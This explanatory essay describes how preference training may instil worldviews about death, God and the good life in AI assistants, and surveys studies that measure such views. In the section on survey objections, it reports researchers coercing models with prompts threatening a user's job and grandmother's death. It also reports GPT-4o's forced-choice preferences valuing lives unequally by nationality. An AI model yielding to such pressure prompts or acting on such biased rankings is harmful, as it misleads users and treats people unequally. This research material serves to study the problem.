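# The worldviews AI assistants learn from human preferences on meaning, death, religion and the good life

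## How an assistant learns from people's choices between answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In one stage of training, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the model is then adjusted to make answers like it more likely. These choices shape the length and style of the assistant's answers. When the prompts touch on God, death or how to live, they can also give the assistant a worldview, even if neither the developer nor the people choosing meant to teach one.

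*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and shows the openings of two replies. One is "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", and the other is "Remember that healing takes time". Both are kind, and neither asserts anything about God or an afterlife. A reader might prefer either one for reasons unrelated to religion, perhaps because it sounds less clichéd.

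Still, the replies rest on different assumptions. The faith reply depends on the mourner being a believer and on belief being what supports people in grief. The secular reply is based on the idea that grief heals with time, whatever has become of the person who died. A widow who expects to meet her husband again may find the secular reply inadequate, while an atheist may find the faith reply presumptuous. A model that learns to console in one of these ways also learns the assumptions behind it.

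### From web text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a model until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how a base model and an assistant continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built by further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Web text includes both sermons and leaflets on bereavement counselling, so a base model could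 presumably continue a sentence about loss in either style.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example conversations. Only its predictions of the assistant's side are scored, so it learns to write replies rather than users' questions. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 human-written examples were enough for a leading open dataset; Lambert now puts the useful number at around a million prompts. If the examples include a reply to a grieving user, the model learns to imitate it, but training at this stage doesn't compare that reply with others.

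People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. To collect preference data, the developer therefore has the model generate two or more answers to a prompt and pays raters to choose between them. Each human choice costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten. Anthropic's early rating screen had an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the training used only which answer the rater preferred. A slight preference for the faith reply would therefore have counted the same as a strong one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not the correct one, only better than the alternatives shown. If both answers to an arithmetic question are wrong, the rater still chooses one. For the two condolences, nobody can say what the correct answer would have been.

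### The reward model

Raters cannot sit beside the model and judge every answer it produces in training. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how much raters would like a given answer. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To connect that number with the recorded choices, developers commonly use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

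P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt, and A and B are two answers to it. The reward r(x, A) is the number that the reward model assigns to A as a reply to x, and r(x, B) is the reward for B. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees the prompt and both answers chooses A. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, where e is the constant 2.718… If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a probability of one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability that the rater chooses A is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, about 0.88.

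The formula comes from assuming that every answer has a hidden positive strength p, and that A's chance of being chosen over B is its share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e raised to the power of the answer's reward, then divide the top and bottom by p(A), we get the logistic form. If raters choose the faith reply three times out of four, it is three times as strong as the secular reply, and the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

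Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is only about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, but about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, in which case training changes the model considerably.

The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every answer's reward would leave them unchanged. A high reward means that raters would tend to choose the answer over the alternatives, not that it is true or wise. The formula also doesn't account for who the rater is. Suppose half of the raters are devout and always choose the faith reply, while the other half are secular and always choose the other. The gap between the two rewards that best fits their choices is zero, as it would be if all of them had tossed a coin. Lambert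 similarly notes that low agreement among raters may mask differences between users that the reward model averages over without resolving.

### Making the chosen answers likelier

In the classic method, the model then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the model towards the kinds of answer that score well. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model may settle on a single high-scoring answer. Even with the penalty, this stage can amplify the preferences of a majority.

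Rafailov and colleagues also proposed a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops both the separate reward model and the trial and error. For each recorded pair, DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It makes the largest adjustments for the pairs that the model currently ranks most wrongly. The method works because any reward has a best possible model under the penalty, and rearranging the equation for that model gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. The equation contains a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical to compute, but the sum is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. DPO changes little for the two condolences, because it rests on the same assumption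 about how raters choose, and a dataset in which the secular reply usually wins will push the model in the same direction under either method.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a math problem or runs a piece of code. A program can't check whether a condolence is good, so training on such matters still depends on judgments made by people or, increasingly, by other models.

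### Written principles and AI raters

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced the best-known version of this in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model drafts an answer, criticises and revises it using one of the principles, and repeats this several times with different principles. The developer then fine-tunes a model on the final versions. Next, a model receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. These choices, which cost less than a cent each, replace human choices in the preference data, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

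In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) see legibility as the main advantage of using a constitution. Ordinary preference data leave the values unstated and carry the biases of whoever made the comparisons, whereas anyone can read a constitution, cite it and argue with it. That seems right, but the AI rater still has to interpret the principles. Suppose one principle is to prefer the more comforting reply. The rater must then decide whether a mourner takes more comfort from faith or from the thought that healing takes time, and the constitution doesn't record that decision. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while AI preference data have less noise and more bias. Human raters will disagree about the two condolences, but a single AI rater that leans towards one may favour it in every such pair in the dataset.

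### Contested existential questions

A contested existential question is a question about meaning, death, religion or the good life on which informed and reasonable people disagree. Examples are whether a human life has a purpose that nobody chose for it, whether anything of a person survives death, whether God exists, and whether a daughter should give up a career abroad to look after her parents. The grieving user asked none of these questions, but the two replies rely on different answers to some of them.

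Beltoft and colleagues would mark a clause in an AI constitution as contested only if disagreement about it persists after informed deliberation, belongs to a constituency rather than scattered individuals, and concerns norms rather than facts that evidence could settle. Their test is useful here too, but the last condition needs some loosening. Whether God exists is a question of fact, but it counts as contested because no evidence now available brings informed people to agree.

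Factual questions are often closely related to contested ones. An assistant can be wrong about what Catholic doctrine holds about purgatory, which is a matter of record, but whether purgatory exists is contested. Existential questions also differ from those of party politics, which concern what the state should do and who should run it. Whether parliament should legalise euthanasia is a political question, while whether a dying woman does right to choose the hour of her death is an existential one that she would face under any law. In practice the two kinds of question overlap, and a person's answer to one often predicts their answer to the other.

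The definition also excludes questions on which one answer is plainly harmful. Philosophers and religious traditions have long disagreed about whether suicide can ever be justified, but a user in despair who asks whether to die tonight is not asking for that debate, and it would be terrible for an assistant to set out both sides. A question also isn't contested in this sense just because people give different answers to it. Some people will tell an interviewer that a man may beat his wife, but the word "reasonable" in the definition excludes that view. Deciding what to exclude takes moral judgment, and people will dispute some borderline cases.

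### The World Values Survey and its two axes

To describe where an assistant stands on such questions, researchers need a record of where people stand. They most often use the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) reports that the survey has covered more than 120 societies. Local teams interview samples of the population in repeated waves. The 2017 to 2021 questionnaire instructs interviewers to explain that there are no right or wrong answers. Among other things, interviewers ask whether the respondent believes in God, life after death, hell and heaven, and whether the basic meaning of religion is to make sense of life after death or of life in this world.

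The answers differ widely from country to country. One item asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 for "not at all important" to 10 for "very important". In the United States in 2017, 15.7% of respondents chose 1, according to *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). In Egypt in 2018, 96.8% chose 10 and nobody chose a number below 5, according to IHSN's matching entry, *World Values Survey* (2023). These percentages are unweighted, but no weighting would close a gap of that size.

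Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the national differences on two scales, the Inglehart–Welzel axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects attitudes to religion and authority. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy, tolerance and quality of life. They derived both scales using factor analysis, which finds a few underlying scales behind many correlated answers. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that the two scales account for over half of the variation between countries in more than twenty measures of basic values.

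Five survey items are enough to reproduce each axis. The table shows each item, the answer that marks the traditional or survival end, and that answer's correlation with the axis across 65 societies in the 1990s, as listed in *World Value Survey Data*.

| Axis | Survey item | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God in one's life | Very important | .91 |
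| | Qualities to encourage in children | Obedience and religious faith over independence and determination | .88 |
| | Abortion | Never justifiable | .78 |
| | National pride | Strong | .78 |
| | Greater respect for authority | A good thing | .72 |
| Survival to self-expression | Priorities for the country | Order and stable prices over free speech and a say in government | .86 |
| | Happiness | Not very happy | .81 |
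| | Homosexuality | Never justifiable | .78 |
| | Signing a petition | Has not and would not | .77 |
| | Trust in other people | One has to be very careful | .56 |

A country's place on the map is the average of its respondents' scores on the two axes. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and plot it beside the countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for instance, scores people's and models' answers the same way. It puts each item on a common scale, then takes a simple average of the items to get the position on each axis.

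The map's correlations hold between national averages and may not hold among people within a country; plenty of devout people sign petitions. "Secular-rational" also covers more than "not religious", since weak national pride moves a respondent in the same direction as indifference to God. The World Values Survey's own *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) presents the drift towards secular and self-expressive values as an "emancipatory moral progression". Many believers at the other end of the map would reject that judgement, but the coordinates can be used without accepting it.

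A further limit, which matters more for grief, is that none of the ten items concerns death. Across countries, the traditional end of the map correlates strongly with belief in heaven (.87) and less strongly with the view that euthanasia is never justifiable (.62). A position on the map is therefore indirect evidence at best of what a person, or a model, takes death to be. Direct evidence comes from the questionnaire's yes-or-no items on life after death, hell and heaven, and from its ten-point scales on suicide and euthanasia.

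## Implicit philosophy: when a pattern of answers is a worldview

Assumptions like those behind the two condolences can appear in everything an assistant writes. An assistant's implicit philosophy is the set of stable assumptions about contested existential questions that a reader can find in what it says, how it frames a question and what it leaves out, whether or not it states them.

An assistant's stated opinion is only one piece of evidence for its worldview. When asked directly about life after death, an assistant may reply that nobody knows, but then advise a widow in ways that make sense only if her husband is gone for good. In that case, its implicit philosophy is that death is final.

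The term also doesn't imply belief in the full sense, with whatever understanding or experience that involves in a person. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warned that words such as "believes" and "thinks" lead people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Later writers define belief more narrowly. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) counts a model as believing something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) points out that this is a stipulated definition, not a theory of what belief is. People can therefore use it without deciding whether Claude really believes anything.

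An implicit philosophy has to appear by default, when nobody has assigned the model a role. If a user asks for a monologue by a medieval abbot, any belief in heaven it expresses is part of the character. Even a short instruction can change some answers. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told eight models "You are a philosopher", the models' ratings of how good, safe and purposeful the world is hardly moved, but their answers to a broader questionnaire shifted towards a spiritual account of what exists. A researcher who leaves such a sentence in the prompt may end up describing the role instead of the model's default views.

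Style is easier to set aside, because an assistant can drop its bullet points or warm tone without changing its assumptions. As a rough check, a reply assumes a worldview if it fits only users who hold a particular view of death, God or the good life.

### Stances, frames and omissions

A stance is the easiest form of worldview to spot because anyone can see the claim and dispute it. For example, an assistant asked "What happens after we die?" might answer that consciousness ends when the brain stops working.

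A frame is harder to dispute than a stated claim because the assistant never asserts it. Suppose a man writes that he still talks to his dead wife every evening. One assistant treats his grief as a symptom to manage, telling him that this is a common way of coping and suggesting a counsellor if it starts to affect his sleep. Another treats it as a spiritual passage in which the two are still in touch, telling him that love doesn't stop at death and asking what he senses in reply. Neither says outright whether his wife still exists. In a similar example from Lopez-Sola and colleagues, an assistant that assumes people are good may encourage a user to forgive someone who wronged them, while an equally helpful one that assumes people are selfish may advise caution.

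Omissions are hard to challenge because there is no statement to dispute. If a grieving man asks how to mark the anniversary of a death, an assistant might suggest a walk, a favourite meal and a donation, but no Mass or prayer. Each suggestion is fine, and one such answer is not evidence of a worldview, but a hundred would be, provided that religion was relevant to the people asking. The omission may be more common on other subjects, since *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that models bring up religion more readily when discussing grief than in most everyday advice.

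### Tests a pattern has to pass

A model's wording is partly random, so a single answer is weak evidence of a worldview. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) proposed checking whether a model's position holds across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations. Such checks should also include repeated runs of the same question.

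To test whether an assistant's answer to "What happens after we die?" is stable, a researcher would ask it many times, then try "Is there anything after death?" and "Where is my mother now?", in a chat and as a survey item, in several languages. A change of answer is not always a failure. An assistant that describes the resurrection to a user who writes in Arabic and the shutdown of the brain to one who writes in English has no stable answer about death, but it might be following a stable rule of answering from within the user's probable culture. That rule is also a philosophical assumption, and an atheist in Cairo would notice it because the answer would assume beliefs they don't hold.

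Recent models answer fairly consistently when questions are repeated or reworded. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 items of a questionnaire on what the world is like, which includes "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose", the models' scores correlated at 0.99 with their scores on the original wording. On a second questionnaire, of 42 worldview questions, two runs of the same model differed on 13% of questions on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. Claude Opus 5 differed from itself on only 5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash differed from itself on 21%, almost as much as two different models do on average, so it is hard to say what is distinctive about its worldview. People are not perfectly consistent either. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which compared questionnaire values with choices in everyday scenarios, human participants' answers were consistent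 within a single session only 69.4% of the time.

Coherence depends on how answers to different questions fit together. An assistant that says consciousness ends with the brain shouldn't tell the next user that his grandmother is watching over him, unless he has made clear that he believes it. Other answers constrain each other less. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, put items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, to three small models from 2024. On a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), people averaged +0.58 on belief in God and +0.61 on life after death. The models scored +0.03 on God and −0.73 on life after death. The models' two positions don't contradict each other, but a researcher who had asked only about God would have guessed their position on death wrongly. Libovický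 (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured whether a model's answers relate to each other as people's do, and found that good average agreement with people doesn't guarantee that they will.

The hardest test is whether a model's survey answers match the advice it gives in its own words. For example, its answer to a question about the afterlife could be compared with what it tells a widower who still talks to his wife. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ran a test of this kind on general values such as tradition and security. They gave eight open models two standard values questionnaires, then calculated how likely each model was to produce replies expressing different values to 104 real queries from chat logs and advice forums. The two questionnaires ranked a model's values in a similar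 order, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the questionnaire rankings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the ranking from the replies. People's questionnaire profiles, by contrast, did help predict which replies they identified with.

The gap between survey answers and advice seems to arise partly because questionnaire items reveal what they measure. When Song and colleagues disguised the items, the models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent. The gap may not be the same size for questions about death, but a model's survey answer about the afterlife can't replace reading the advice it gives.

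### The objection that surveys create the worldview

Critics of these surveys have an argument that threatens the whole enterprise:

1. Left to itself, a model often won't choose between a survey's options.
2. Researchers therefore force it to choose.
3. Its choice then depends on how they force it and how they word the question.
4. When it writes freely, it often takes a different position.
5. A pattern that depends this much on the method of asking belongs to the method and not to the model.

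If all five hold, the worldview is an artefact. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provided the classic evidence for the first four. It used the Political Compass Test, a list of 62 propositions on politics, religion and sex with no neutral option. When the models were not forced to choose an option, three of the four GPT versions never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant of the ten models failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid replies, the model stated that it could not express an opinion. The researchers then added prompts to force a choice, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

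When pressed, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral if asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed if asked for its "view". Similar rewordings moved both GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B further across the political compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When asked to write a blog post or an opinion piece instead of choosing from set answers, each model switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the propositions. Neither switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any of them, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had made them more likely to agree.

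Those models are obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions. Changing only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human answers.

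The 2026 results on paraphrasing weaken the objection that answers depend on wording, but not the objection that questionnaires force a choice, because both of Lopez-Sola and colleagues' questionnaires still require the model to pick an answer. Answers also still depend on context. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 worldview questions in a fresh session but declined all 42 after a 60-message conversation with another copy of itself. Six other models did answer after such conversations, and their answers tended to move away from mechanistic explanation and towards the view that nature is conscious. A user who brings up death late in a long conversation may therefore get a different answer from the one in the survey.

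Even so, the fifth premise is too strong, because a model's exact coordinates on the compass may be an artefact while the direction of its leaning is not. Both models stayed in the same quarter of the compass under every rewording that Röttger and colleagues tried, and on some propositions they gave the same answer however the question was put. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also points to evidence that models lean in the same political direction from one questionnaire to another.

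The argument also applies only to worldviews inferred from forced answers. Framing and omissions also appear when an assistant isn't forced to choose, and the way it declines to choose can follow a pattern. If it always opens with what science has established about death and then lists what "some religions" hold, many believers would say it has taken a side.

### Evidence that larger models have coherent preferences

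Other researchers have embraced forced choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, a study led by the Center for AI Safety, showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options. They then looked for a set of numbers that would account for the choices:

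P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ(x) is the average value, or utility, of outcome x inferred from the model's choices, and σ²(x) is the variance of that utility. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. The formula is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. If x's average utility is 1 point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

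Arbitrary choices would not fit any such set of numbers. The fit improved steadily as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. GPT-4o's rankings were also largely consistent across seven languages. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time, which is some evidence that the rankings carry over to free answers.

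The most disputed finding is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues gave the same model comparisons between the same countries, but let it answer on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. Either result could be an artefact, since a model may have learned to answer neutrally even when it has a preference, and a forced choice may exaggerate a difference that hardly exists.

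Mazeika and colleagues account for indifference by presenting each pair of options in both orders and averaging the answers. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled "A", which averages to an even split. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. These results are a reasonable reply to the charge that the rankings are noise, but they don't show that a slight preference in a forced choice affects what the model does elsewhere.

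Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly, and found no such effect. They first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven newer models. For outcomes about saving the lives of followers of different religions, the fitted utilities predicted 98.6% of the choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

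Coherence is a modest requirement. A model that always chose the outcome with the more pleasant wording would never produce a cycle. Coherence also may not extend to numerical judgements. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items and found that no single set of utilities could reproduce the answers. But those judgements were about somebody else's preferences, so they bear only indirectly on the models' own.

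A further difficulty with contested existential questions is that a model's preferences don't show what it takes to be true. In *AI Values Dashboard*, the Center for AI Safety's Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) rank people, companies, countries, sports and Pokémon by how much AI models value them, and report clear differences in whom the models favour. A preference for one Pokémon over another could be stable in every language without amounting to a philosophy. Forced comparisons could be extended to death by asking whether a model prefers a world in which the dead live on to one in which they don't. But plenty of atheists would prefer the world with an afterlife, so the answer wouldn't show whether the model assumes there is one when it advises a widow.

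### What "worldview" can fairly mean

Röttger and colleagues recommend making "local" claims about a model's values, tied to a particular setting, rather than "global" ones. A local claim might be that a model, writing in English with no assigned role, treated death as the end in 90 of 100 replies to bereaved users. Such a claim describes a pattern in the replies, so it can be true whether or not the model believes anything.

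A broader pattern of answers can fairly be called a worldview when its direction stays the same under rewording and translation, the answers to related questions fit together, and the model's free-form advice agrees with its survey answers. Where survey and advice disagree, the advice should count for more, because it is what users receive. A model may also meet these conditions on one subject but not on another. It might have a settled way of treating death but no settled view of what a daughter owes her parents, and crediting it with a complete philosophy of life would then be misleading. None of these studies can support calling a forced-choice answer the model's "true" view or saying that the model wants its users to share that view.

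## Preference: what a choice between two answers records

Suppose a user writes that her father died in March and asks whether he still exists somewhere. A rater sees two replies. One is "Nobody can tell you that for certain. What did he believe?" The other is "Yes. He is at peace, and you will see him again." The rater picks the cautious reply, and the dataset gains a row marking it as chosen and the consoling reply as rejected.

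The rater's choice has several possible explanations, so we can't infer from it that she doubts there is an afterlife. She may have rejected the consoling reply because she thinks it false. But she may believe in heaven and dislike the wording, which could come from a sympathy card, while the cautious reply at least takes an interest in the father. She may also accept every word of the consoling reply and still think that a computer program has no business promising a stranger a reunion with the dead. Or she may have been tired after rating dozens of pairs that afternoon, and would choose the other reply tomorrow.

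A person may choose one answer over another because they agree with its claims, like its manner, or think it is what an assistant should say. They may have several of these reasons at once, or no stable preference. The dataset records the choice the same way in every case.

Each possible reason for the rater's choice implies a different lesson for the next question, though. If she agreed that death is final, a model that learns from her should also treat it as final when a widower asks about his wife. If she liked the answer's manner, the model should ask more questions, and it could take heaven for granted while asking them. If she objected to a machine making promises about the dead, the model should be just as reluctant to tell a user that death is the end. If she chose at random, the model should learn nothing from her choice. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot distinguish these cases.

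Instructions to raters can favour one motive over another. Many projects give raters a rubric, but Zhang and colleagues told the raters for Community Alignment to go by their own opinions and to ignore what "the company or others might value". That discourages raters from choosing on behalf of an imagined public, but it still doesn't separate agreeing with an answer from liking the way it is expressed.

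A researcher could separate these motives by varying the comparison. If the rater changes her choice when the consoling reply also asks about the father, manner probably decided the original choice. If she would accept the same words from a hospital chaplain, she objected to hearing them from a machine. If she reverses her choice a month later when nothing has changed, it was not stable. Preference datasets rarely include such variations because each one means paying for another judgement on a topic the dataset already covers.

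### Raters without a settled view

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers using RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) should check whether a rater's response reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other people's. They begin with the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, many of their answers were close to random. These people seemed to have no opinion to report, and researchers call their answers non-attitudes. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds "I don't know" to the options. A rater who must choose between two replies to a grieving daughter doesn't have that option.

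Other people do arrive at a preference, but they construct it on the spot from whatever is on their minds. Patients choose differently when a doctor says an operation has a 90% survival rate than when the doctor says it has a 10% mortality rate. Similarly, a rater might value accuracy in the reply about the father after judging a string of medical questions, but comfort after judging questions about friendship. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still carries some information, because it shows which considerations the rater is ready to weigh.

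Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or compare the rater's choices on different items that involve the same value. None of these checks would reveal that two raters understand the task differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may choose consistently, and their disagreement over the consoling reply would look like a difference in values when it is partly a difference in how they understand the question.

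The researchers looked for evidence in PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people scored answers from 21 language models. They found 44 cases in which one rater scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Another rater scored a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

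Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed none of those four as a non-attitude. This is weak reassurance, because they used that label mainly for content they could not imagine anyone having a preference about. A value-laden item was therefore very unlikely to receive it, even if its scores were erratic.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people scored how harmful it would be for an assistant to answer various prompts. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. They also simulated panels of five raters who decide by majority whether a prompt is harmful. They report that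 removing the less consistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale.

The 13 points are the difference in average harm rating between the more consistent half of the raters, who were stricter, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. According to the appendix, the labels of 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent half judges, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. Some labels may therefore flip because different people are judging, regardless of how consistent they are.

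The measure can also make raters look inconsistent when they are drawing distinctions. A rater who scores a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 has widely varying scores within the theme, while one who gives every prompt in the theme 95 looks consistent. This could account for part of the link between consistency and strictness.

Harm labels also differ from existential questions. Most people have never thought about boron controls, but a practising Catholic has heard about the resurrection since childhood and would probably give the same answer about it next month. Her view of what an assistant should say about it to a bereaved stranger may be much less settled, since few people have had reason to consider that. If so, raters' choices about death could rest partly on firm beliefs about death and partly on opinions about assistants that they form on the spot. None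 of these studies ran the four checks on such a pair, so this remains a guess.

In the PluriHarms data, how important religion was to a rater did not predict how inconsistent the rater was, and neither did age, education or politics to any useful degree. A developer therefore couldn't fix the inconsistency by recruiting a different sort of person.

Filtering raters for consistency would be risky on these questions because it would over-represent people who are sure. Many people honestly waver about death, hoping for an afterlife on some days and doubting it on others, so inconsistent answers don't prove that a rater is careless. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend keeping constructed preferences but interpreting them with caution, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters produces a better reward model.

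### Why a stable preference is still not a value

Even if a rater would pick the cautious reply every time, her preference is still a poor substitute for her values, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. It can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. Values such as honesty, health or beauty are "thick" because applying them means describing a thing as well as approving of it. People form their preferences from such values, and different values can lead to the same preference. For example, a rater who finds the consoling reply dishonest and a rater who finds it too sentimental will make the same choice, but they may choose differently on the next pair if the honest reply is the sentimental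 one.

The second part of the argument concerns values that resist comparison. The consoling reply might comfort the daughter more while the cautious one might be more truthful, and a rater could find neither better overall without finding them equally good. Philosophers often test for this by slightly improving one option. If the replies were equally good, correcting a clumsy phrase in one would settle the choice, so a rater who still can't decide didn't find them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom.

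A reward model cannot represent two replies as incomparable, because it gives each one a score, and two scores are either equal or one is higher. The developer could let raters decline to choose, but the model would still have to score both replies.

One proposed alternative to training on raters' preferences is to train an assistant to meet the standards appropriate to its role, as negotiated by the people affected. Instead of asking which reply raters prefer, a developer would ask which one a good assistant should give to someone in mourning. This would make explicit a motive that was hidden in the raters' choices. Devout and secular raters may still disagree about what a good assistant owes a mourner, but it would be clearer what they disagree about.

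Defenders of preference data have a practical reply, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly concede. Reward functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a complete list of what someone prefers in every situation would be enormous and give little guidance in a new one. Any replacement has to be similarly compact. A defender might add that the reward model processes the full text of both answers as well as the ranking. If a rater picks the honest answer over the flattering one in a hundred pairs about work, money and illness, the reward model can learn to score honesty highly even though nobody wrote the word "honesty".

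That reply works when the answers vary in many independent ways, but not when two qualities always occur together. If every comforting answer in the dataset also assumes an afterlife, no number of choices can show whether people prefer those answers because they are comforting or because they believe in heaven.

### Collecting raters' reasons

One way around this is to ask raters why they chose as they did. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on such explanations, called Grounded Constitutional AI. In its example, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both candidate answers, the assistant politely says it doesn't understand. The rater preferred the longer answer, which names the two puzzling words and asks for more context. The rater's written explanation was about tone. The shorter answer had asked the user to rephrase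 "in English", which came across as snarky. Without that explanation, anyone trying to infer a principle from the choice would probably conclude that the rater values detail.

The method starts from thousands of such explanations in an existing dataset, HelpSteer2. A language model rewrites each one as a general principle, and software groups similar principles. The model then summarises each group, and the summaries that best predict raters' choices go into a constitution. Bell and colleagues add principles from statements about how AI should behave, which PRISM participants wrote before rating any answers. They add these because explanations of particular choices mostly concern how the answers differ, so if a model never insults anyone's religion, no rater will think to praise it for that.

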